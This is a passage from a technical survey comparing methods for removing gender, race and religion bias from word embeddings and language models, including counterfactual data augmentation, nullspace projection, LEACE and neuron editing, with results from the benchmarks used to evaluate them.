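| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard debiasing increased the gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues attribute this to the neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography. In the original embedding, these words have small gender components that vary between biographies and obscure the clearer signal from words like "she". For example, the gendered words might contribute +0.02 to a biography's average gender component for a woman and −0.02 for a man, while the neutral words contribute anything from −0.20 to −0.10. The total is then a poor indicator of gender. If standard debiasing sets the neutral words' contribution to zero, the sign of the total always matches the person's gender.

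Strong debiasing also removes this signal. Neutralizing every word and then equalizing the pairs gives "he" and "she" the same vector. The full effect required both steps. Neutralizing alone produced a gap of 0.103, larger than with the original vectors, presumably because "he" and "she" still differed in other directions. Replacing each pair with its average, without neutralizing, reduced the gap to 0.080.

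Even strong debiasing left about three quarters of the original gap. This method would also be unsuitable for coreference resolution and other tasks that require distinguishing "he" from "she".

### Removing a direction from sentence vectors

With a contextual model like BERT, a correction has to work on sentences that nobody has seen in advance. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, adapted Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to this case. Their method, often called SentenceDebias, has four steps:

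1. Choose words that differ only in the group, such as "he" and "she", or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".
2. Find real sentences that contain one of these words, and make a copy with each of the others. The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken opinion videos.
3. Compute the vectors of all these sentences, and use principal component analysis to find the k directions v₁ to v_k that best capture the differences between matching sentences.
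4. Subtract the components along these directions from the vector h of any new sentence.

h_new = h − Σ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

The method has no equalizing step because nobody can list every pair of sentences that differ only in gender. For a similar reason, it treats all sentences as neutral, so it removes gender even from "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning.

Debiasing reduced the average size of the SEAT effect for BERT from 0.354 to 0.256. Using only simple templates like "This is ___" in the second step reduced it to 0.298, so varied sentences helped. The method still failed on some tests. On the test of male and female terms with career and family words, the effect went from 0.108 to −0.437, so the association reversed and became stronger.

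Debiasing lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews from 92.7% to 89.1%. Liang and colleagues had expected some loss, since sentiment labels can be correlated with gender. They also had to find the bias directions again each time they fine-tuned BERT.

### Letting classifiers find the directions

Principal component analysis depends on word pairs that people choose. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find the relevant directions instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats two steps:

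1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a direction w.
2. Remove every vector's component along w, so that this classifier gives all of them the same score:

x_new = x − (x·w)w / ‖w‖²

A new classifier can usually still predict gender from another direction in the altered vectors, so the program trains one and removes its direction too. It repeats this until no linear classifier predicts gender more accurately than always guessing the larger group.

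On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing learned directions was much more effective than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions, compared with 80.7% after they removed the differences between the vectors in ten hand-picked word pairs. The male and female clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also largely disappeared.

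Other signs of gender remained. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Part of this remaining correlation may be harmless, since "chemist" can count as male-leaning simply because it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male. A small neural network could still predict a word's original lean with 85.0% accuracy. The method is designed to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender, but a neural network can combine the remaining numbers in nonlinear ways.

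Removing one direction per round can also discard useful information. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios dataset. This reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.184 to 0.095, but lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Many rounds of nullspace projection may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and changed words' neighbours less. Nullspace projection did better on WEAT, but the researchers doubt that it removes subtler forms of bias, partly because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender.

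To remove group information that is encoded nonlinearly, *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaced the linear classifiers with neural networks. At each vector, the method approximates the network with a linear classifier and removes the direction this classifier uses. That direction can differ between vectors.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training removes group information while a model is learning its task. It involves three networks. An encoder turns a text into a vector, a task classifier uses the vector to predict, say, sentiment, and an adversary uses the same vector to predict the author's group. The adversary learns to minimize its own loss, while the encoder learns to minimize

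task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The minus sign rewards the encoder for vectors that help with the task but not with predicting the group, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. If training works perfectly, the adversary predicts the group no better than chance.

An encoder's vectors can still contain demographic information when the adversary fails to predict it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders until the adversary's accuracy on held-out data was at chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, which predicted the demographic attribute substantially better than chance. This happened across several tasks, attributes and datasets. One likely reason is that the encoder is trained against one particular adversary as that adversary changes, while the new classifier trains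 on vectors that no longer change. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

Ravfogel and colleagues add that adversarial networks are hard to train and need a task to learn, which makes them less suitable for a general-purpose embedding. A later method, RLACE, keeps the adversarial setup but uses simpler components. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as training a linear predictor to recover the attribute and a linear transformation to prevent this, where the transformation can remove only a limited number of directions.

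### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, calculates the edit directly instead of training classifiers. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier has nothing to work with exactly when every group has the same average vector. They then derived the edit that makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance:

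r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W is a whitening transformation, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that are correlated with the group after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of x that is linearly related to the group.

With two groups, the formula simplifies. If δ is the difference between the groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, then

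r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Suppose embeddings for women average (1, 0) and those for men average (−1, 0), with equal numbers of each. Each coordinate has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. Deleting the first coordinate turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 4. LEACE turns it into (0.5x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 3. Both edits make the group averages equal, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts.

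After this edit, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, including the log loss that logistic regression minimizes. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average vector, a constant prediction therefore does at least as well as the classifier.

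Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios. The typical gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the occupation classifier to the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This undid about two thirds of the improvement, even though gender still could not be linearly predicted from the vectors across the dataset as a whole.

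### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only the groups' averages, so groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose each vector is a single number. All the men are at 0, half of the women are at −1 and the other half are at +1. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds. A nonlinear classifier could classify everyone correctly by squaring the number. Even a cutoff at 0.5 would correctly classify all the men and half of the women. With equal numbers of each, that is 75% accuracy, although no linear classifier could achieve a lower log loss than giving everyone the same probability. He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still rank members of one group above members of another. They add that the guarantee applies to the data used to calculate the edit and may not hold for new data.

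Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. This matters for language models because each layer processes its input nonlinearly. If a developer edits the vectors at one layer, later layers could turn the remaining information back into a form that a linear classifier can use.

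Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Because each edit changes the input of all later layers, the method passes one layer's edited vectors to the next layer before calculating that layer's edit. This would be impractical with nullspace projection. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions without fully succeeding, while LEACE removed 17.

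Removing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect, so the model had clearly relied on the part-of-speech information. This experiment concerned only grammar and doesn't show how removing gender or race would affect a language model.

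Removing group information can also remove information that a task needs. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this with a sentiment classifier for tweets, half of them in African American English and half in Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the positive tweets, nullspace projection lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, it reduced the gap in true positive rates between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Dialect was a good clue to sentiment in this second case, so removing information about dialect also removed information about sentiment.

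He and colleagues proved in November 2026 that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women are nurses compared with 20% of the men. Suppose also that within each profession, women and men have the same average vector, n for nurses and s for surgeons. The difference between the overall averages for women and men is then

(0.8n + 0.2s) − (0.2n + 0.8s) = 0.6(n − s)

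This is zero only if n equals s, and then the average vectors no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons. An edit that equalizes the overall averages must therefore either remove this distinction or leave a difference between women and men in the same profession. Such a remaining difference may explain why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalizes group averages within each task class, such as among nurses and among surgeons. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary LEACE, and its remaining leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. They tested it only on image embeddings, so its value for text is unknown. Ravfogel and colleagues had already used a similar idea, training each of their gender classifiers on people from a single profession.

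The choice between the two versions depends on what the developer considers fair. Ordinary LEACE gives women and men the same average score overall, which resembles demographic parity. The newer version gives the same average score to women and men who share the same correct answer, which is closer to equalized odds.

### Changing neurons in a generative model

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that changes individual neurons in models that generate text, without further training or extra instructions in the prompt. The method first finds words that trigger stereotypes in the particular model. The program inserts candidate words into sentences like "The gender of this sensitive person is" and records the probabilities that the model gives to "male" and "female". The words that produce the most one-sided predictions become the test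 words. For Llama 3.1 8B, these included "gentle" and "nurturing".

The next step estimates how much each neuron contributes to the bias. In small steps, the program raises a neuron's activity from zero to its normal value, and adds up the resulting changes in a bias score B:

contribution = normal activity × average of (∂B/∂activity) over the steps

Lin and colleagues used two bias scores. The forward score measures how confidently the model predicts a group from a stereotyped word. The backward score measures how much the model's choice of stereotyped words changes with the group named. For each score, they fixed the activity of the neurons that contributed most to it at a constant value. They considered only neurons that feed into the model's final layer, which turns its internal vector into word probabilities.

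The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for a simpler alternative, telling the model to avoid stereotypes. The BBQ figures are averages for gender, nationality and religion. The last row shows the difference between how often the model chose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped pronouns.

| Test | Original | Instruction in the prompt | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender (ideal 50) | 77.3 | 81.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
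| BBQ, ambiguous questions answered correctly | 54.5% | 75.1% | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions answered correctly | 91.2% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| WinoBias, pronoun gap (ideal 0) | 25.3 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

The backward version handled ambiguous questions almost as well as the instruction did, and it lost less accuracy on the unambiguous ones. Its largest effect was on WinoBias, where it nearly eliminated the preference for stereotypes. On StereoSet, a clear preference remained, though many of that benchmark's items are faulty.

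The choice of neurons mattered, since changing the same number of randomly selected neurons generally left the StereoSet scores further from 50. But an intervention just before the final layer does not change any earlier processing, so it can stop an association from affecting the next word without removing the association from the model.

### Aligning the structure of a model

In *UGID*, Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to change the earlier processing as well. Their method trains a model to process two versions of a sentence in the same way when they differ only in a word like "he" or "she". It treats each layer as a graph, in which the nodes are the vectors for the words and the edges represent attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the words before it.

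The researchers had found that making attention alike greatly reduced bias in GPT-2 but had a much weaker effect in models with billions of parameters. They concluded that the bias could move from the edges to the nodes, so UGID constrains both.

For the edges, it uses a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A contains the attention weights, and D records how much attention each word receives, adjusted for the length of the text. Comparing the eigenvalues of two such matrices shows how similar the overall patterns of attention are. Eigenvalues are usually expensive to compute, but words in these models can only attend to themselves and earlier words, so all the entries on one side of the matrix's diagonal are zero. The eigenvalues are then just the diagonal entries. For a sentence x and its swapped copy x′, the two main parts of the training loss are

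edge loss = weighted average of (λₜ(x) − λₜ(x′))²

node loss = weighted average of ‖hₜ(x) − hₜ(x′)‖²

where λₜ is the eigenvalue for word t and hₜ is its vector. The weights are larger for words that the pronoun attends to. Other parts of the loss keep the model close to its original behaviour.

Training a model only on these losses might remove the information that a king is male. Ding and colleagues therefore included pairs such as "king" and "queen" as anchors, for which the model has to keep its original predictions. The training set had only ten pairs of sentences about occupations and six anchor pairs.

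The table compares UGID with CDA and another fine-tuning method, KLAAD, on LLaMA-3-8B. A bias ratio of 1 is ideal.

| Measure | Original | CDA | KLAAD | UGID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias ratio, prompts like those in training | 7.14 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Bias ratio, unfamiliar prompts | 9.00 | 1.16 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy on gendered definitions | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Internal difference between swapped sentences | 5.198 | 3.813 | 3.576 | 0.058 |

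All three methods removed most of the measured bias, and their bias ratios are similar. UGID stands out on the last row, but its training directly minimizes the kind of difference that row measures, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked. Even a small difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" sentences, if consistent, could be enough for a classifier to tell them apart.

UGID's advantage over KLAAD on definitions is more relevant to everyday use, because a model that confuses "king" and "queen" has lost ordinary knowledge. But the evidence for this advantage is weak. All the accuracies Ding and colleagues report on this test are 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests that the test had very few questions.

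## How the two remedies compare and combine

A developer can both swap words in the training text and debias the vectors, but the combinations don't always work well. Some replace a bias towards men with one towards women.

### Coreference with fixed and trainable vectors

Lu and colleagues tested CDA and the debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues on two neural coreference systems. The first system uses fixed word vectors from an existing embedding. In the table, F1 measures how well the system groups words that refer to the same person or thing, and AOB is the aggregate occupation bias.

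| Remedy | F1 | AOB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 3.00 |
| Debiased embedding | 67.1 | 2.03 |
| CDA | 67.4 | 1.03 |
| Both | 67.1 | 0.51 |

Alone, CDA removed about two thirds of the bias and the debiased embedding about one third. Together, they left an AOB slightly below the roughly 0.70 that would have remained if each had removed the same share as it did alone. This makes sense because a system with fixed vectors can inherit bias from the embedding, and its other layers can learn additional bias from the coreference examples. Accuracy hardly changed.

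The second system starts with word2vec vectors but adjusts them as it trains. A developer can therefore debias the vectors before training, after training, or both. The last column gives the signed average, which is positive when the system favours male pronouns.

| Remedy | F1 | AOB | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Vectors debiased before training | 68.8 | 2.50 | 2.24 |
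| Vectors debiased after training | 66.0 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Vectors debiased before and after | 66.5 | 1.38 | −0.54 |
| CDA | 69.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| CDA, vectors debiased before | 68.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| CDA, vectors debiased after | 66.1 | 2.03 | −2.03 |
| CDA, vectors debiased before and after | 65.9 | 2.89 | −2.89 |

Debiasing the embeddings before training achieved little. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model relearned the bias during training, because debiasing them again afterward still had a large effect. If the embeddings had stayed neutral, the second debiasing would have had almost nothing to remove.

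Debiasing after training worked about as well as CDA but lowered F1 by three points. Combining it with CDA was worse than using either alone. In the last two rows, the AOB exactly equals the size of the signed average, which can only happen if every occupation is biased in the same direction. The system now linked both engineers and nurses more readily to "she", and in the last row the bias was almost as large as the original. Lu and colleagues describe this as overcorrection but don't explain it in detail. Possibly, CDA had already balanced the scores for the vectors as they stood at the end of training, and changing those vectors upset the balance.

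The most useful combination was again CDA with vectors debiased beforehand. It had the lowest AOB of the eight, though its advantage over CDA alone was much smaller than in the system with fixed vectors. It also left a slightly larger overall lean towards men.

### The same remedies in a language model

Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model on 36,718 sentences from Wikipedia, about a fifth of which contained a gendered word. The model learned its word vectors from scratch, so the researchers could debias them only after training. A perplexity of 83 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 83 equally likely next words.

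| Remedy | Perplexity | AOB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 0.054 |
| Vectors debiased after training | 1,128.2 | 0.015 |
| CDA, grammatical version | 84.0 | 0.029 |
| CDA, naive version | 83.6 | 0.008 |

Debiasing the vectors reduced the measured bias by 72% but ruined the model. Its later layers had learned to work with the original vectors and then received different ones without further training. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method also rescales vectors to length 1. If Lu and colleagues kept that step, it would have changed even the vectors of words with no gender component.

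Naive CDA came out best partly because the test creates its pairs of openings, such as "He is a" and "She is a", with the same naive swap. Naive CDA therefore trains a model to treat those openings alike, which is why Lu and colleagues expected it to do well. The grammatical version leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so it makes fewer swaps in Wikipedia, which has many sentences about named people. Its higher AOB doesn't show that it would be more biased in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues attribute its slightly higher perplexity to chance.

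This model had little bias to begin with. Its AOB of 0.054 means that the probability of a typical occupation differed by about 5.5% between the male and female openings.

CDA also limited how much bias grew as loss fell, both in the language model and in the coreference system with fixed vectors. With naive CDA, the language model's bias rose briefly at the start and then stayed near zero.

Trhlik and colleagues found a similar relationship between language ability and bias in later models. Ability correlated with scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs at 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine small ones. However, when they trained a small model themselves, it acquired most of its bias early, and its language ability kept improving after the bias had levelled off.

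### Detecting sexist tweets

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tested both remedies on a task where false positives matter more directly. They used about 18,000 tweets, a third of which experts had labelled as sexist. The dataset's creators had found sexist tweets by searching for terms like "feminazi". A classifier trained on the dataset labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist.

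Park and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network. A convolutional network (CNN) looks for patterns of three to five words and keeps the strongest match for each. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads the words in order and updates a running summary. Their attention model is a GRU that reads in both directions and learns how much weight to give each word.

The test for bias put male and female terms into templates such as "You are a (adjective) (identity term)", with offensive adjectives like "disgusting" or harmless ones like "great". The templates produced 576 matched pairs, or 1,152 sentences. Bias was measured by FPED and FNED, which here are the gaps between women and men in false positive and false negative rates.

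All the classifiers trained on the sexism data were biased against sentences about women. With word2vec vectors, the FPED was 0.254 for the GRU, 0.263 for the CNN and 0.306 for the attention model. Park and colleagues suggest that networks that focus on a few words more readily use "woman" as a clue.

Starting from random vectors reduced the GRU's FPED to 0.136. But its AUC on the templates was then only 0.536, barely better than guessing, so the FPED may be low because the classifier can hardly tell the classes apart.

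They also trained the same networks on a different set of 60,000 tweets, of which 18.5% were abusive or hateful. On the same templates, none of these classifiers had an FPED above 0.045. This result suggested a third remedy. They trained a network first on the larger, less biased set, then replaced its final layer and continued training on the sexism data at a slower learning rate.

The table shows the main results for the GRU and the attention model, averaged over ten runs. "Ordinary AUC" is measured on held-out tweets from the sexism dataset.

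| Network and remedy | Ordinary AUC | Template AUC | FNED | FPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, none | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| GRU, debiased embedding | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| GRU, gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| GRU, embedding and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| GRU, first training on the larger set | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| GRU, all three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |
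| Attention, none | 0.890 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.306 |
| Attention, debiased embedding | 0.885 | 0.656 | 0.291 | 0.330 |
| Attention, embedding and swapping | 0.877 | 0.689 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Attention, all three | 0.855 | 0.912 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

Gender swapping accounted for most of the reduction in bias. The debiased embedding alone slightly increased the FPED in both networks, from 0.263 to 0.337 in the CNN. The embedding is poorly suited to this problem because Bolukbasi and colleagues' method removes gender from neutral words but keeps "woman" and "man" distinct. The classifier could therefore still learn from the tweets to associate "woman" with sexism. Once swapping had removed that pattern from the tweets, the debiased embedding reduced the gaps a little further.

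For the GRU, the combination made errors much more equal between women and men, but not much rarer. It cut the FNED by 98% and the FPED by 89%, and lowered ordinary AUC by 0.014. The template AUC was still only 0.667, which means that in a third of the pairs of one offensive and one harmless template sentence, the harmless one got the higher score (counting ties as half).

Training first on the larger set raised the GRU's template AUC to 0.761 but left most of the gap between women and men. Using all three remedies raised the attention model's template AUC to 0.912 and reduced its FPED to 0.030. The GRU also became more accurate on the templates with all three, but its gaps were larger than with only the debiased embedding and swapping. The CNN benefited least from using all three, with a template AUC of 0.703 and an FPED of 0.095.

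Some of the gain from the larger set may come from a mismatch between the tasks. "You are a disgusting man" is offensive but not obviously sexist, so a good sexism classifier could reasonably give it a low score. The templates count this as an error. Training first on general abuse teaches the network to recognise words like "disgusting", which should improve its score on the templates.

Using all three remedies also lowered the attention model's ordinary AUC from 0.890 to 0.855. Park and colleagues suggest that the initial training lowered AUC more than the other remedies did because detecting abuse differs from detecting sexism. Part of the loss may also be harmless, since the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets, and a classifier can score higher on them by treating "woman" as a clue.

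### Five methods on pretrained models

The 2018 experiments used small networks built for one task. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compares five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and covers race and religion as well as gender.

They applied CDA by giving each finished model some extra pretraining on swapped Wikipedia sentences. They represented the editing of vectors with two methods, nullspace projection and SentenceDebias. The other two methods were:

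- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Here it meant extra pretraining with more of the network switched off than usual, which might disrupt the learning of unwanted associations.
- Self-Debias, which uses the model's own knowledge of stereotypes. It adds a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender", sees which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real output. The weights and vectors stay the same.

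The table shows results for gender. The ideal score on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs is 50, and a higher StereoSet language score is better. Meade and colleagues scored CrowS-Pairs by the words that differ between the two sentences in each pair, whereas the original method uses the words the sentences share, so the two methods' figures aren't comparable.

| Method | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, language score | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, perplexity |
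|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 55.3 | 83.0 | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 |
| Nullspace projection | 57.3 | 51.2 | 80.6 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 52.3 | 84.2 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 52.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 |

Both methods that edit vectors did better than CDA for gender, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues found. On SEAT, nullspace projection reduced BERT's average effect size from 0.620 to 0.204, while CDA increased it to 0.722. Meade and colleagues suggest that methods like nullspace projection do well because they try to remove all gender information from the vectors.

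The choice of tests probably matters too, since each remedy looked better on the test closest to what it changes. SEAT measures gender information in the vectors, which nullspace projection removes. Lu and colleagues tested how a system behaves when "he" becomes "she", a change that CDA trains the system to ignore. CDA also had less chance to reduce bias in the later study, which applied it to a model that had already finished pretraining.

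The ranking changed again for race and religion, where CDA did better than both methods that edit vectors on all six tests of BERT. Nullspace projection moved BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3 to 68.0, further from the ideal, while CDA reduced it to 56.7. Trhlik and colleagues later found something similar with BERT and two smaller models. Nullspace projection aimed at gender lowered the overall bias score, but the version aimed at race did not, and that version also reduced accuracy.

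Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall. Nullspace projection did better on gender in both BERT and GPT-2, but Self-Debias improved both models' StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores for gender, race and religion. However, Self-Debias only adjusts the words a model produces, so it can't help a developer who wants to build a classifier on the model's vectors.

Some of these differences are too unstable to support a ranking. After SentenceDebias, GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for religion fell from 62.9 to 35.2, so a preference for stereotypes became a slightly stronger preference against them. The religion subset has only 105 items. On SEAT, CDA appeared to increase GPT-2's gender bias from 0.113 to 0.480, but the original model had shown no significant bias, which made Meade and colleagues doubt the test.

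### Lower bias scores from worse models

A model that chooses at random gets a perfect score of 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. A remedy can therefore improve these scores by damaging the model, and Meade and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested made language ability worse. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet score for gender but more than doubled its perplexity. The loss of language ability makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement is a real reduction in bias.

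CDA and dropout were exceptions in BERT, where a version of perplexity suited to masked models fell from 4.47 to about 4.1 or 4.2. Meade and colleagues think the extra training on Wikipedia may have caused the drop, since the test text also came from Wikipedia.

Parihar and colleagues report an extreme case in which BERT with nullspace projection had a nearly perfect StereoSet bias score of 49.2 but a language score of only 50.3. Guessing between a sensible option and an unrelated one would give 50. Meade and colleagues measured a language score of 80.6 for nominally the same method and model, so the damage seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

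StereoSet has a combined score that penalises this kind of failure:

combined score = language score × min(bias score, 100 − bias score) / 50

A perfect model gets a combined score of 100, and one that guesses gets 50. In Parihar and colleagues' results, BERT scored 64.0 before any treatment, 49.4 with nullspace projection and 56.7 with ordinary CDA. By this measure, both remedies made BERT worse. For GPT-2, CDA raised the score slightly, from 57.0 to 59.4. The formula is only one way to weigh reducing bias against preserving language ability. A developer whose classifier doesn't need to generate text might accept a much larger loss of language ability.

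Performance on other tasks suffered less. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's average score of 77.7 fell by at most 1.5 points, and GPT-2's rose by 1.2 points with CDA. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn what it needs for the task.

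### Larger models

The 2021 ranking does not hold in the one recent study that tested both remedies on a model with billions of parameters. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared CDA and nullspace projection with their own method, HEIMAT, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023). The ideal score is 50 throughout.

| Method | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
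|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 63.0 |
| CDA | 58.3 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Nullspace projection | 60.4 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| Self-Debias | 54.9 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| HEIMAT | 54.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 53.2 |

In BERT, nullspace projection worked better for gender bias and CDA worked better for racial bias. In Llama 2, CDA did as well as or better than nullspace projection on gender but made both race scores worse. Self-Debias still did better than either method on three of the four tests.

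HEIMAT is closer to CDA than to projection. It first uses prompts to find out which group words a model associates with a situation, such as working in a hospital. It then creates versions of a prompt that differ only in the group and fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions for all of them. If pᵢ is the model's probability distribution for version i, and p̄ is the average over the n versions, the loss is

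L = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. CDA only encourages equal predictions by showing the model balanced text, but this loss penalises every difference directly. The effect on other kinds of bias was mixed. After treatment for gender and race, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion moved from 71.4 to 43.8, which is closer to 50, but its score for age moved from 55.2 to 63.2.

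Lan and colleagues measured Llama 2's GLUE performance only for HEIMAT, where the average fell from 52.3 to 52.0. It is therefore unclear how much CDA and nullspace projection reduce this model's ability.

Lan and colleagues' results for the smaller models are less reliable as a comparison. Several match those of Meade and colleagues to two decimal places but appear next to a different baseline. For example, both studies give GPT-2 a StereoSet gender score of 64.02 after CDA. Meade and colleagues' original model scored 62.65, so CDA made it worse, but Lan and colleagues list the original at 65.58, which makes the same result look like an improvement. They also give nullspace projection a score of 67.25 on BERT, where Meade and colleagues reported 57.25. Parihar and colleagues' GPT-2 scores have a similar problem, with Self-Debias and SentenceDebias swapped compared with the 2021 study.

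Self-Debias also looks less safe in larger models. *BiasEdit* (2025), which presents a method for editing selected parts of a model's weights, found that Self-Debias lowered language scores by up to 39 points in Mistral-7B and 40 in Llama-3-8B. The editing method lowered them by up to 9 and 13 points, respectively. The comparison has no CDA results for either model.

Researchers working on current chat models tend to leave out both older remedies. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) describes swapping and projection as techniques for relatively small models like BERT and GPT-2, and notes that nobody had yet compared the newer methods comprehensively. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) compares its method with eleven earlier ones on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but includes neither CDA nor nullspace projection.

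Even new work on BERT often omits them. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, discuss both remedies but compare their method with four others. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises a model's average loss over all the training sentences. Their approach builds on a different goal, which is to minimise the loss on whichever group of sentences the model handles worst:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

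They fine-tuned BERT on 157,076 sentences about gender, race or religion. The StereoSet bias score was 52.3 with their method and 59.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, which is a fairer control than the untreated model. The language score was also slightly higher with their method (85.4 against 83.8). It is less clear why the method works, because it groups sentences by the kind of bias they concern, and its loss doesn't directly compare sentences about women with sentences about men. CDA makes that comparison through its matched pairs.

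## Whether a reduction in bias lasts through later training

Most developers fine-tune or prompt an existing model, so debiasing a model before its release helps them only if the reduction in bias lasts through that later work.

Researchers have asked three different questions about this, and each needs its own kind of experiment:

- Does a correction survive fine-tuning? Researchers debias a model, train it on a task without any further correction, and compare it with a model that had the same training but no debiasing.
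- Does bias in a pretrained model cause bias on a task? Researchers raise or lower the pretrained model's bias, keep the task data the same, and check whether the results on the task change.
- Do the two kinds of bias correlate? Researchers measure both and change neither.

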